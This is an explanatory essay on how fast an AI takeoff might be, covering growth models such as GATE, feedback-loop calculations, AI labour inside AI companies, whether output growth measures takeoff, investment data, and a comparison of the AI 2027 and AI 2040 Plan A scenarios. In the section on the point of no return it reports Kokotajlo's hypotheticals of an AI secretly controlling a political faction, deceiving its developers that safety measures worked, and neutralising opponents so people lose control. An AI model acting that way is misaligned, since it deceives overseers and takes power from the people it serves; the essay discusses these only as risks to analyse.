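Davidson's growth model also gives a reason to use AI for research. If technology and physical capital stayed the same, unlimited cognitive labour would raise GDP only about fourfold, because it can't replace physical inputs such as the bricks in a house. Once the economy has billions of AI workers, assigning more of them to production adds little output. Research can raise the limit by improving technology.

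Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) describes the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, in which an imaginary planner chooses how to split AI labour between research and the rest of the economy. The planner aims to maximise the total value of people's consumption over time, and decides at each moment how much output to save and how to divide the savings between chips, research on chips and software, and ordinary capital.

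The planner also divides computing power between training AI, which lets it do more kinds of task, and running it, which gets more work done. More of one can partly make up for less of the other. Under one of the model's assumptions, using 100 times as much computing power on each problem improves an AI system's abilities about as much as training it with ten times as much. But a company has to train a system only once to make any number of copies, whereas it pays for computing power every time a copy does some work.

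In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Potlogea and Ho (2025) report that under GATE's standard settings, growth can exceed 20% a year once AI has automated 30% of tasks, and 30% a year once it has automated 50–70%. Those settings put the elasticity of substitution between tasks at about 0.6, twice the value that Jones and Tonetti use, but Potlogea and Ho find that growth usually still accelerates a great deal when tasks are much harder to substitute for one another.

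GATE calculates that a planner should have invested $25 trillion of the world's money in AI in 2025, about a quarter of world output. That is about as much as the world invests in everything in a year, and 50 times the $500 billion planned for OpenAI's Stargate data-centre project.

Full automation would be worth so much that it could justify a very large investment. Potlogea and Ho put the world's total pay at about $50 trillion a year, and AI that could do everyone's work might earn much of that. By this rough measure, investing $25 trillion would be worthwhile if it brought full automation forward by six months.

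Potlogea and Ho tested two possible reasons why real investment is so much lower than the planner's in their model. AI companies keep only part of the benefit of their research, but including this in the model barely changes the planner's initial investment. Investors also can't be sure how many tasks AI will be able to automate. Adding a 50% chance that AI can never automate more than 30% of tasks cuts the initial investment from 24% of world output to about 15%, which is still far above actual investment.

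They suggest other explanations, including future regulation, taxes on AI profits, the unknown cost of automating physical work and investors' tendency to copy one another. They also accept that the model may be wrong in ways that investors can see. They conclude that the result is some evidence that the world underinvests in AI, though AI's possible harms count against investing more.

Their last explanation, that the model is wrong, deserves more weight than they give it. If the optimal investment in a model is 50 times what people with their own money at stake choose to invest, the model probably leaves out something important. GATE doesn't include delays in spreading technology through the economy, or treat the robots that manual work would need separately. Potlogea and Ho consider its standard forecast of 23% growth in 2027 extremely unlikely. They trust its general conclusion more,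 because growth still accelerates after they add several obstacles. With limits on what AI companies earn from research, uncertainty for investors, and displaced workers unable to change jobs, growth is 12% a year when AI has automated 40% of tasks.

GATE can't be used to determine whether AI labour will go into research, because it doesn't model AI researchers separately. Progress depends on how much money the planner spends on research, so AI speeds it up mainly by making the world richer. Potlogea and Ho explain that in GATE, software could improve a thousandfold in a year only if the whole economy also grew by more than 1,000% a year. In the model, therefore, an intelligence explosion can't happen before output has changed much.

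### Combining research with reinvested output

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy with several research sectors whose discoveries help one another, and which spends part of its growing output on further research. In this model, selling AI labour conflicts less with using it for research than in the company example, because the extra output pays for later research.

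Cunningham and colleagues express the condition for self-sustaining acceleration using a table of feedback effects. Each entry shows how many per cent faster one thing improves or accumulates when there is 1% more of another. Growth accelerates if the table's largest eigenvalue is above 1.

A case with two entries on each side shows what this means. Suppose 1% better software makes software improve 0.8% faster, and 1% more chips makes the stock of chips grow 0.7% faster, both measured in absolute amounts per year. Neither loop can sustain itself, because each needs at least 1%. Suppose also that 1% better software speeds up the accumulation of chips by 0.3%, for example by raising output, and that 1% more chips speeds up software by 0.3%. The table is then

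| | 1% better software | 1% more chips |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of software progress | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Speed of chip accumulation | 0.3% | 0.7% |

The matrix's largest eigenvalue is about 1.05, so growth accelerates even though each loop would fade without the other. If the two links between software and chips were 0.2% instead of 0.3%, the eigenvalue would be 0.96 and growth would fade. When both loops are too weak to sustain themselves, growth still accelerates if the product of the links between them exceeds the product of the two shortfalls. Here the shortfalls are 0.2 and 0.3, so their product is 0.06. The product of the links is 0.09 when each is 0.3% and 0.04 when each is 0.2%.

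Davidson and colleagues also run a simple simulation based on recent trends in AI. In the simulation, growth becomes infinite within six years if AI does all software research and only 5% of the work in other sectors. No real economy can grow infinitely fast, so the six-year figure is when the model breaks down, not when output would take off.

The simulation suggests that even a little AI labour outside software research could matter a great deal. But it assumes, rather than predicts, that AI does all software research while people still do 95% of the work elsewhere. Chan and colleagues could accept this order of events, whereas Erdil and Barnett think it very unlikely.

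Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* draws on mathematical work by Halperin and Houlden, two coauthors of the 2026 paper. It gives the odds that various feedback loops could keep progress accelerating on their own:

| Feedback loop | Chance of sustaining acceleration by itself |
|---|---|
| Better AI software | about 50% |
| Better chip technology | about 65% |
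| Producing more chips | about 80% |

These are judgements rather than measurements, but they suggest that the loop most likely to last is the one that needs the most physical work. AI software can improve quickly without new factories, but progress might fade if a company or country used AI only to improve software. To keep accelerating, it would then need to move AI labour from research into chip plants, power stations and construction.

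### Where AI labour works now

AI already does a lot of the work at the companies that build it. Chan and colleagues report that AI's share of the code Anthropic approves rose from low single digits to over 80% between January 2025 and May 2026. By August 2026, AI was doing 26% of Anthropic's research and development with only broad human supervision, up from 1% in March. OpenAI says that practically every part of the company uses AI, and Google says that AI helps with almost all its programming and technical design.

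These figures show that AI companies are quick to use AI in their own research. They come from the companies themselves, though, and Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of the work AI had led. AI may also take over the easiest work first, so 26% of the work isn't necessarily 26% of the value.

The figures also don't show what share of AI labour goes into research. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips could run about 20 million expert-level AI researchers. AI labour equal to 10,000 researchers, perhaps more than any leading AI company employs, would use about 0.05% of that capacity. Even if the estimate is ten times too high, the share would be only 0.5%. So AI could do most of a company's research while nearly all of its AI labour went to customers.

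Researchers need computing power for experiments as well as for running AI systems, and experiments took up most of OpenAI's research computing in 2024. A company could therefore use a large share of its chips for research while only a small share of its AI labour went to research. Forecasters who treat computing power and AI labour as the same thing can miss this difference.

The share of OpenAI's research computing used for AI programming rose a hundredfold, but the company didn't say where the share started, so the shift towards AI research may have been small. The share can't have started above 1%, or it would now be over 100%. If it started at 0.01%, it is now 1%, and if it started at 0.5%, it is now 50%. The figure also leaves out the computing power that customers use, so it doesn't measure how OpenAI divides its chips between research and sales.

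The companies' spending would be more informative. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a company trying to keep costs down will spend more on the inputs it expects to help most. If a company spends 10% of its research budget on running AI researchers, it presumably thinks that running 1% more of them would raise research effort by about 0.1%. Cunningham and colleagues found no published data on this share and think it is probably still low.

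By Cunningham and colleagues' main estimate, the research loop sustains itself only if each one-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index raises total research effort by about 15%. Older estimates imply that a one-point gain has about the same effect as adding 15–30% more AI labour to research. On the higher estimate, AI labour would have to make up at least half of research spending for the loop to sustain itself. On the lower estimate, even all of it would barely be enough. This calculation is shaky because the older estimates combine separate studies of different tasks and models, but it suggests that the loop is still weak if companies spend much more on salaries and experiments than on AI labour.

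Evidence on customers is also hard to interpret. Records of AI use by occupation can show that programmers ask for a lot of help, but not whether they are improving an AI model or a shop's website. They may also count a quick question the same as a day of unsupervised work. Surveys of AI adoption by American firms count a company where a few people use a chatbot the same as one that has handed whole jobs to AI, so they show how widely AI has spread but not how much work it does.

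Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey by Yotzov and colleagues that asked more than 5,000 executives how AI had affected their firms. Nine in ten reported no effect on productivity or employment in the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and output by 0.8% over the next three years, which implies about 0.6% fewer workers. Executives may overlook small time savings, and a survey covering three years gives little weight to the latest AI systems.

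So far, the order of events looks more like the one Chan and colleagues expect. AI has changed work inside AI companies a great deal, while most executives elsewhere report no effect. But this partly compares the use of AI at AI companies with its results elsewhere. Other firms may also be using AI widely without seeing much effect yet. AI companies' revenue has also been roughly tripling each year, so customers are buying more AI labour too.

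## Whether output growth is a good measure of takeoff

Kokotajlo rejects economic growth as a measure of takeoff because he cares most about the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. He argues that this point could easily come years before growth speeds up, though it could also come years afterwards.

### A point of no return before growth speeds up

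More capable AI would cause both faster growth and a loss of human control. But different abilities might cause each, after different delays, so Kokotajlo thinks anyone who expects them to arrive together has to explain why. To speed up the world economy, AI has to do many jobs more cheaply than people, and companies have to design products, build factories and displace established competitors. A single very able system might be enough to gain political power. Kokotajlo imagines one that secretly controls a political faction and costs a million dollars a day to run, which is less than 0.001% of world output.

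An AI system with harmful aims might do damage without taking power, just by convincing its developers, over the objections of a few worried researchers, that their safety measures had worked. AI with no aims of its own could also do damage, for example if people used it for propaganda until public debate was too poor to deal with the risks. In a cold war, rival governments might keep the best AI research for themselves, so that it added little to output.

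Christiano's definition of takeoff could give misleading answers in some cases. In one of Kokotajlo's examples, a government builds an AI system that is as capable as a person but costs $10,000 per hour of thought. Hardly any employer would pay that for ordinary work, but the system is clever enough to neutralise its opponents quickly, and people lose control almost at once. The definition still counts this takeoff as slow, because the system takes years to become cheap and output doubles over a four-year period before it first doubles within a single year.

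Kokotajlo would rather judge the speed of takeoff by the conditions before the point of no return. He asks whether smaller accidents give people a warning, how many different AI systems and developers there are, and how widely people understand the danger. He accepts that these are harder to measure than output.

### The colonial example

Kokotajlo's main historical example is European colonial expansion. Cortés conquered Mexico in two years. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies. Kokotajlo thinks that by then other peoples could do little to prevent European dominance. Yet the industrial revolution began only around 1760, and world output did not grow much faster until about 1850.

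A commenter replied that growth was already unusually fast by 1700, and gave figures for population, which is easier to estimate than output:

| Annual population growth | Britain | Spain | World |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1000–1500 | 0.14% | 0.11% | 0.09% |
| 1500–1700 | 0.39% | 0.13% | 0.18% |
| 1700–1820 | 0.76% | 0.28% | 0.41% |

Even 0.14% a year was fast for the time. If the world's population had grown at that rate from 5000 BC to AD 1000, it would have multiplied about 4,000-fold, but the usual estimates are closer to 50-fold. Kokotajlo conceded that the example supported him less than he had thought, and that output in the leading countries is a better guide than world output.

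The commenter also described a modern equivalent, in which American output doubles in 15 years and then again in seven. An observer might not be sure of the new trend until the end of the second doubling, when life would already have changed a great deal. Kokotajlo found this plausible, so the two may not disagree much.

Not all the population figures support the commenter. Spain did much of the early conquering, but its population grew hardly any faster after 1500 than before. The example still suggests that a country can gain a decisive advantage abroad without unusual growth at home. However, European diseases did much of the damage in the Americas, and Kokotajlo himself warns against relying heavily on historical analogies.

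### Why Christiano expects growth first

Christiano argues that weaker AI systems would change the economy before anyone could build the strongest one, partly because the weaker systems would be so profitable. If a company can raise enough money to train a system that could take over the world, then six months earlier someone else could almost certainly have spent half as much on a system that would merely transform the world, and earned enormous profits in the meantime. A rival seeking military power could likewise have bought a large advantage earlier for less.

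Christiano also expects AI to spread through the economy faster as it improves, so systems of middling ability should spread at a middling pace. In a later discussion with Kokotajlo, he added that companies could develop AI products much faster than they developed earlier products, so AI products might have time to raise output before a much better system arrived.

In *Comments on "Takeoff Speeds"* (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021), Yudkowsky objected that laws and slow institutions would hold weaker AI back. Scientists can already design a vaccine in a day, so designing one in an hour would achieve little if approval still took months. Christiano's argument also depends on weaker systems having time to double the economy before AI far surpasses people, which is unlikely if that point is only a few years away.

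Christiano and Yudkowsky also disagreed about how much money would go into AI beforehand. Christiano expected trillions of dollars of investment, mostly in the hope of future profit, and probably trillions in revenue. He estimated spending at the time to be roughly $10 billion a year on AI research and $100 billion on hardware research. Yudkowsky said his own view practically ruled out the future Christiano described.

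Investment has since moved a long way towards Christiano's forecast. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) puts the capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle at about $755 billion for 2026, up from $155 billion in 2022. Output has not sped up in the same way. The American economy grew by 2.2% in the year to the end of 2025. Yudkowsky would expect this, but Christiano could too at this stage, so investment is better evidence about who was right.

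### Prices that collapse

Measuring output gets harder when AI makes some goods extremely cheap. Suppose people spend half their money on goods that become 10 times cheaper, and the other half on goods whose prices stay the same. The old basket now costs 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55 of what it used to, so the same spending buys 1/0.55 ≈ 1.8 baskets. If the first half becomes 10,000 times cheaper instead, the same spending buys 2.0 baskets. Those goods are a thousand times cheaper than in the first case, but measured output is only 10% higher.

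In reality, people would change what they bought. Suppose they still spent half their money on the cheaper goods, and so bought 10 or 10,000 times as many of them. Statisticians could value the purchases of both years at the new prices or at the old ones. American statisticians take the geometric mean of the two results, which gives the middle row of this table:

| Prices used | Growth in output if half becomes 10 times cheaper | If half becomes 10,000 times cheaper |
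|---|---|---|
| New prices | 1.8 times | 2.0 times |
| Geometric mean | 3.2 times | 100 times |
| Old prices | 5.5 times | 5,000 times |

If the larger price fall took ten years, the economy's average doubling time would be ten years at the new prices, a year and a half by the American method, and about ten months at the old prices. The same takeoff could therefore count as slow or fast depending only on the choice of index.

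The gap between the methods depends on how much more of the cheap goods people want. If they always bought the two kinds of goods in equal amounts, all three methods would give 2.0. That would be a fair measure of how much better off people were, since they would have little use for 10,000 times as much of one kind, but a very poor measure of how much AI had improved.

New goods cause a different problem because they had no price the year before. If AI finds a cure for a previously untreatable disease, statisticians can record what patients pay for it and how the price later falls, but they generally miss the benefit of having a cure at all. Free software is also hard to count. If a household replaces $100-a-year tax software with a free AI assistant that does the job better, spending on software falls by $100.

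Some investment also lowers output before raising it. The economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt point out that technologies such as the steam engine and the electric dynamo required costly reorganisation, which can reduce output at first. If a firm with 100 employees assigns ten of them to reorganise its work around AI for two years, it may produce about a tenth less in those years. Statisticians usually treat the reorganisation as a cost, not an investment.

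Building data centres counts towards output whether or not the AI they house turns out to be useful. Wachter and Wachter report that AI investment accounted for about a fifth of American growth in the year to the end of 2025. Growth might therefore speed up only because companies are building for AI, before AI itself produces much.

### Physical output and Korinek's two islands

Some forecasters avoid these price problems by counting physical output. Binder measures his growing economy by its energy output, and Davidson and Hadshar count robots. A tonne of steel is the same amount at any price, and factories, ships and power stations all need steel. Physical output is also a better guide to what matters in a long war than the value of goods in shops.

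Physical measures work best when the economy makes more of the same goods. They miss most improvements in quality, so a count of chips leaves out growth in transistors per chip. They can also miss the start of a takeoff. In the 2021 discussion, Christiano expected steel production to stay flat or even fall while trillions of dollars went into AI, because new manufacturing capacity would go into making computers.

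A deeper problem is whose output to count. In *Comments on GWP Growth*, a review of a draft report on explosive growth, Korinek observes that economists designed GDP around human needs. It counts final goods, meaning what people consume and the capital goods firms invest in, such as server farms. But the electricity and maintenance an AI system uses are intermediate goods, like the flour a baker buys, so they don't add to GDP separately. If AI made energy more expensive for everyone else, the real output available to people could fall.

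Korinek illustrates this with two islands that trade, one inhabited by people and the other by AI systems. The people sell oil and their technology hardly improves, while the AI systems sell services and their technology doubles every year. These services are wonderful but make up only a small part of what people consume, and people pay more for energy each year. Human GDP grows modestly, while the AI island's almost doubles every year. Korinek thinks this could go on indefinitely and considers a takeoff with a stagnant human economy one of his central scenarios.

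Suppose people spend 2% of their income on AI services, and the price of those services halves every year. The falling price adds about 0.02 × 0.69, or 1.4 percentage points, to the annual growth of human output. After ten years the AI economy has grown about a thousandfold, but AI services have made human output only 15% larger.

The example works partly because the AI systems are on a separate island with its own accounts. If they were in the United States and doubled their stock of servers, robots and power stations every year, the new equipment would count as investment in American GDP, so an industrial explosion would show up clearly. Better software could much more easily go unmeasured, because statisticians usually value software that a company writes for its own use at what it cost to produce. If AI wrote that software for almost nothing, it would add almost nothing to GDP, however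 much it improved the next AI system.

### What investment suggests about growth

Companies invest before they can sell the results, so capital spending may give earlier warning of takeoff than output does. Wachter and Wachter use capital spending to estimate how productive the five largest investors expect AI to be. Their estimate rests on the assumptions that companies invest only as much as they expect to earn back, and that a company needs capital in proportion to its productivity.

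The five companies spent $155 billion in 2022. If this only replaced worn-out capital, and a quarter wore out each year, they owned about $620 billion of capital. From 2024 to 2027 their spending should total about $2,452 billion. Suppose AI makes them m times as productive, so that they expand their capital m times in the first year and afterwards only replace what wears out. In billions of dollars, their spending is then

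620 × (0.25 + (m − 1) + 3 × 0.25m) = 2,452

The solution is m = 2.7, which means the companies are investing as if AI had become 2.7 times as productive. The AI sector previously produced only about 3% of American output, so this increase in productivity raises total output by about 5%.

Wachter and Wachter then suppose a 50% chance of another jump of the same size in 2029, and again in 2030. The last column of the table spreads the gain over the seven years from 2024 to 2030 and adds ordinary growth of 2% a year.

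| Further jumps | Probability | Extra output | AI's share of output | Average doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 5.4% | 8% | 25 years |
| One | 50% | 19.7% | 19% | 15 years |
| Two | 25% | 58.2% | 39% | 8 years |

The last scenario is called a singularity, but its average doubling time is eight years, twice the four years in Christiano's definition. In May 2026, Elon Musk forecast faster growth than in that scenario, with the economy probably doubling in five or six years.

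Only the first row is an estimate from investment. Wachter and Wachter chose the 50% chances to represent the greatest possible uncertainty, so the data do not support one scenario over another. No company has officially forecast its spending for 2027, which makes up more than two fifths of the total, but the estimated jump would still be 2.4-fold if spending that year only matched 2026.

The more serious problem is that the companies' expectations may be wrong. As Wachter and Wachter acknowledge, investors in the late 1990s built far more fibre-optic cable than customers needed. Each company may also be investing as if it will win most of the market, which they can't all do. On the other hand, cautious managers may be investing too little. The calculation helps us estimate what companies expect, but it is weak evidence of how fast the economy will grow.

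### Other indicators

Other measures could show a takeoff at different stages. The table compares them, with recent figures where they exist.

| Indicator | What it captures | What it misses | Recent figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity use | Growth in computing and industry | More efficient chips and software | Data centres may need 235 gigawatts by 2030 |
| Robot production | Automation of physical work | Office work and research | Latest doubling of the world's robots took six years |
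| AI company revenue | Work that customers pay for | AI that companies keep for themselves | Roughly tripling each year |
| Capital spending | What investors expect | Whether they are right | About $755 billion in 2026 for five companies |
| Capability indices | What AI can do in tests | How much work people give it | 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Research speed-up | How much AI helps to improve AI | Effects outside research | Technical workers' own estimates run from 1.4 to 4 times |

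The electricity figure is a forecast by the research organisation RAND that Wachter and Wachter cite from a 2026 SpaceX share prospectus. It is only about 1% of the world's current energy use of 20 terawatts. Electricity use is hard to hide, so it might show that a country was secretly building an enormous data centre. But a software explosion like the one Chan and colleagues describe needs no extra chips, so electricity use might not rise.

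Revenue could even fall during a takeoff, if a company stopped selling AI labour to use more of its chips for research. A commenter on *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast*, apparently Christiano, suggested measuring the value of assets instead. He imagined alien accountants who valued everything on Earth by the future income it would bring, and thought a fast takeoff fairly unlikely by that measure. The nearest real equivalent is investors' valuations of AI companies, which can rise long before output does but can also rise because of a bubble.

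The speed of AI progress would be the most direct indicator of the research feedback loop, if researchers could agree how to measure it. In the 2021 discussion, Yudkowsky asked what the vertical axis on a graph of AI progress would be. Christiano suggested tracking how much less computing power each task needed every year, or how much results improved for the same spending. Yudkowsky thought the first measure would be interesting but was not sure it would be important. A large fall in the computing power needed for an existing ability could matter much less than the first appearance of a new one.

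### When a doubling time is useful

An economic doubling time is most useful for questions about quantity, such as how soon a country could have twice as many power stations, ships or drones. Physical output in each country is a better measure for these questions than world output at market prices. Christiano originally chose output partly because it should track military strength. This is reasonable if a war depends on what factories can make, but less so if one side could win by breaking into the other's computer networks.

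Output is also a good guide to living standards, as long as people get to consume it. In the early years of Binder's model they don't, so consumption per person would be a better measure.

The doubling time of economic output is a poor guide to when dangerous AI abilities will arrive. At the end of 2025, American output was growing at a rate that would double it in 32 years, while the length of task that AI can complete has recently doubled about every three months. Someone who watched only output would have missed most of that change. A government that waited for growth to rise before preparing for dangerous AI might have very little time left, even if Christiano is right that growth usually comes first.

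Past growth can't be used to predict when such AI will arrive either. Kokotajlo compares trying to do so to predicting future fossil fuel use by extending the trend in global temperature, which reverses cause and effect. Korinek agrees that past growth alone isn't enough to predict when machines will be able to replace labour. He thinks such a prediction would require evidence that machines had gradually become better substitutes for workers over the past two centuries, and he saw no clear sign of this in the data.

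## AI 2027 and AI 2040 compared

The AI Futures Project, a small research group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, has published two scenarios in which early AI labour does different work. In *AI 2027* (April 2025), by Kokotajlo and four colleagues, the leading AI company uses its AI mainly to build better AI. In *AI 2040* (July 2026), the United States and China agree to restrain that work while AI takes over most other jobs. *AI 2027* is a forecast, and the group says in a footnote that it hopes the forecast won't come true. The group recommends the course described in *AI 2040*, which it calls Plan A.

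### From superhuman programmer to superintelligence in nine months

*AI 2027* follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, through a series of AI systems. Each one helps the company improve its algorithms faster than human researchers could alone.

| Date | System | Speed of algorithmic progress |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1, a coding assistant | 1.5 times |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | 3 times |
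| March 2027 | Agent-3, better than any human programmer | 4 times |
| September 2027 | Agent-4, better than any human AI researcher | 50 times |

In AI 2027, superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at every kind of mental work, arrives in December 2027. In the three months before that, algorithmic progress runs at 50 times the normal pace, which amounts to more than 12 years of normal progress.

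The scenario accounts for limited computing power. In September OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies of Agent-4, each thinking about 50 times as fast as a person. That is equivalent to 15 million researchers, but progress is only 50 times as fast because the company doesn't have enough chips for all the experiments it wants to run. Even this speed-up is high, since a ρ of −0.2 in the formula for replacing computing power with labour limits it to 32.

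The rest of the economy has hardly begun to change by then. In late 2026 share prices are rising quickly and junior programmers are struggling to find work. In mid-2027 OpenBrain releases a cheap AI worker, and companies almost stop hiring programmers. Mass production of robots starts only in 2028, after superintelligence. In the nine months between the superhuman programmer and superintelligence, world output would rise by about 2% if it kept growing at 3% a year, and by only about 7% if it grew at 10% a year, so output figures would not show that anything unusual was happening.

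When the AI Futures Project later compared the scenario's predictions for 2025 with events, it found that measurable progress had been about two thirds as fast as predicted. If the rest of the scenario unfolded at that pace, superintelligence would arrive in spring 2029. That is close to the current view of one member of the group, who told a reader that his median was 2028 or 2029. The blogger Scott Alexander, a coauthor of the 2025 scenario, says in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the scenario correctly predicted how quickly coding agents would take over in early 2026. Its argument depends most on the months when AI does nearly all the research, which haven't come yet.

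### What the treaty does to AI research

AI 2040 also starts more slowly. In 2027, AI makes AI research only 1.2 times as fast, compared with 3 to 50 times in AI 2027. But the group hasn't changed its mind about what AI companies would do if left alone. Without an agreement, it expects superintelligence in 2030. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* puts AI that outperforms the top human experts only two months earlier.

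Plan A extends those two months to about five years, which is long enough for output growth to matter. At 85% a year, roughly the plan's projected rate, output rises by 11% in two months and more than twentyfold in five years.

The United States and China begin by pausing the training of new models and declaring where their chips are. They move the chips to data centres that inspectors from both countries can monitor. Training then resumes under a limit on how capable AI may become, which both countries raise at the same pace. They stop raising it around 2035, when AI matches top experts at almost every task, and use the next five years to make sure more powerful systems would be safe.

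The agreement holds back algorithms more than chips, because governments can count chips and, if necessary, destroy them. The AI Futures Project supposes that a secret Chinese project might have computing power equal to 500,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, compared with about 200 million for the whole world at the start of 2029. The secret project would fall far behind if AI improved mainly because companies added chips, but it could keep up by copying better algorithms if those were the main source of progress.

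AI companies also have to publish their algorithms, though not their trained models, which makes research less profitable. The company in the earlier example, which divides its chips between research and sales, would put none into research if rivals copied every gain immediately. Real companies would still gain from being first. One commenter reported that Romeo Dean, a member of the group, accepts that regulation would have to cause most of the slowdown in algorithmic progress.

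Under Plan A, much AI labour still goes into research. About half of the world's AI computing power serves AI research at the start of 2029, before the treaty takes full effect. The treaty restricts research that makes AI more capable, but billions of AI systems later work on making AI safe, and others look for cures for diseases. The remaining AI labour does ordinary work, first in offices and then increasingly in factories. In 2027, 62% of American adults have jobs. By 2036–37 only 8% do, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview with Kokotajlo.

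### Permits for chips and robots

Plan A limits economic growth as well as AI, because unequal growth could be dangerous. Alexander gives an example in Astral Codex Ten in which the American economy grows by 150% a year and the Chinese economy by 100%. If they started at the same size, the American economy would be nine times as large as the Chinese economy after ten years, and America could easily overpower China.

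According to the interview summary, each country may double its economy at most once a year and enforces the limit by capping computing power and letting companies trade permits for it. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a detailed review, quotes a looser rule from the scenario that lets production of robots and computing power quadruple each year. AI-run industry is also restricted to special economic zones, which foreign inspectors can visit.

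The two limits are compatible if output grows much more slowly than the number of machines. If the number of robots and chips quadrupled each year while output grew by 85%, each 1% increase in machines would go with about a 0.44% increase in output. Land, minerals, power stations and human workers would presumably keep output from growing as fast as the number of machines.

A cap of this kind limits the number of machines, but the market still allocates them among uses. If a country issues permits for a million robots and companies want five million, the price of a permit rises until only a million robots are worth running, and these go to the industries where they earn the most. Hospitals and steelworks would bid against each other for robots, and an AI company that wanted chips for research would have to outbid companies that wanted them for office work.

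In 2032 the American caps are 80 million robots and computing power equal to 5 billion H100s, and a robot permit costs around $200,000. With Binder's figures, a $30,000 robot pays for itself in six weeks, or almost 11 months if the cost of the permit is included. The reviewer expected permits to cost more, and these figures support that view. A company would pay more than $200,000 for a permit that lasted several years, unless competition between robots had already made their work much cheaper.

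The caps also suggest that most AI labour would go to office work or research, and that robots' manual work would be scarcer. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second, the same as Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain. By that measure, the United States would have about 60 artificial brains for every robot. The conclusion would hold even if a large share of the chips went to training and experiments, or if the estimate for the brain were off by a factor of ten.

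### Growth of 85% a year

The interview summary gives GDP growth of about 85% a year by 2032–33, which would double the economy every 1.1 years. The reviewer puts American growth at just over 80% a year from 2033 to 2039, a doubling every 1.2 years. Growth would presumably be even faster after 2040, when the restrictions end.

According to a footnote in the scenario, world output rises about 200-fold during the 2030s. That is 7.6 doublings, or one every 1.3 years, with average growth of 70% a year. If the whole world followed the American path, seven years of 80% growth would raise output 61-fold. Output would also have to grow 3.3-fold in the first three years of the decade, for example through annual growth of 20%, 50% and 80%.

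That would be a very quick start, because in Binder's model of American industry, energy output takes four to five years to double the first time even if machines can already do every job. Under Plan A, AI doesn't match top human experts until about 2035. Output could rise earlier if AI instructed human workers, as in the first stage that Davidson and Hadshar describe, though probably by less than they estimate.

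The later growth rate of 85% a year would also be hard to reach. It equals a continuous rate of 0.62, slightly above the 0.59 that Binder calculates for factories that run almost continuously, reinvest everything and use today's methods. People under Plan A consume a large share of output, so factories would need much better methods. Binder's estimates for redesigned production allow for this. The reviewer expects growth of 30–60% a year, under restrictions that he thinks would probably be weaker than the plan's. At those rates, the economy would double every 1.5 to 2.6 years, and output would grow 6- to 27-fold in seven years, instead of 61-fold.

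Figures for household income are less reliable. Alexander reports that the government pays each American a dividend that rises 64-fold, from $25,000 in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035, in dollars adjusted for extreme deflation. Over the same two years, output growing by 85% a year would rise 3.4-fold, and computing power growing fourfold a year would rise 16-fold. The plan ties the dividend to computing power, so part of the increase probably reflects the choice of price index rather than an improvement in people's lives.

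### The scenarios side by side

| | *AI 2027* | AI 2040: Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| Where AI labour goes | Mostly AI research at the leading company | Ordinary work, AI safety and other research |
| What limits growth | Chips for experiments | Permits for chips and robots, and a limit on AI ability |
| Unit of speed | Months between stages of AI | Years per doubling of output |
| When output moves | From 2028, after superintelligence | In the early 2030s, years before superintelligence |
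| Who decides | The company's leaders, later with the US government | The American and Chinese governments |

Plan A would be a slow takeoff by Christiano's definition, because output doubles within four years early in the 2030s and the cap keeps it from doubling in less than one. AI 2027 would probably be a fast takeoff. The difference is mostly due to politics, since the same group wrote both scenarios and still expects research to come first if there is no treaty. The group thinks governments could keep the doubling time to about a year by holding AI back.

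This also means that neither scenario is independent evidence about where AI labour will go. AI 2027 assumes that nobody intervenes in time, while AI 2040 assumes that the American government makes only good decisions but that China acts realistically. The interview summary gives a 5–20% chance that something like Plan A happens.

### Slow factories and nervous investors

A reader with industry experience thought the scenario's growth was too fast. Tasks that sound simple, such as folding sheet metal, are very hard for machines to learn, and factories also need permits and a steady supply of materials. He pointed out that SpaceX, founded in 2002, was only just selling shares to the public, while software companies founded later became well known many years ago. He would expect a large robotics company founded today to mature around 2040.

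In reply to a similar objection, the AI Futures Project argued that energy, chips and factories limit growth, but not enough to rule out the scenario's rates. It also argued that companies close to automating AI research are probably close to developing robots that can build power stations and mines. The second argument is weak because robots need data from the physical world, which is slower to collect. The plan also restrains the progress in algorithms that better robots might require.

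The scale of the build-out is another reason for doubt. If the 80 million American robots were humanoids, their number would have to double about every nine months from 2025 to 2032. Five billion H100s would use 3.5 terawatts of electricity, a sixth of all the energy the world uses now. Chips ten times as efficient would bring this down to 350 gigawatts, still more than RAND's forecast for data centres in 2030. The scenario also places American data centres in Mongolia. When a reader objected that Mongolia's power grid is very small, the group answered that builders would put up new power stations next to the data centres.

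Investors could also lose patience before any of this happens. If AI earns money later than they expect, AI companies might default on their debts and stop building for years. One commenter noted that the largest data-centre companies invested $148 billion in the first quarter of 2026, whereas Anthropic's revenue in May was running at about $12 billion a quarter. He cited an Epoch AI forecast that the data-centre companies' investment would exceed their cash flow by the third quarter.

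The group accepts that such a bust is possible but doesn't expect one. It thinks AI companies are close to automating AI research and large parts of office work, so their revenue should keep growing. This argument relies on the same forecast that doubtful investors would be questioning. A bust would also harm Plan A more than the 2025 scenario, because Plan A needs several times as many chips and robots every year, while most of the acceleration in the 2025 scenario comes from using existing chips better.

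The treaty itself could cause a crash. Another commenter guessed that announcing it would do 30–50% as much damage to share prices as destroying the whole chip industry, because investors couldn't be sure the pause would end. Someone replied that the plan still allows enormous growth in the next ten years, and that investors would also see a good chance of the pause ending soon.

### Better algorithms and more chips

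Several readers thought researchers would find much more efficient algorithms despite the treaty. If superhuman AI could run on modest hardware, control over large data centres would no longer be enough. One reader wanted governments to restrict what AI researchers may publish, as they already do for some radar technology.

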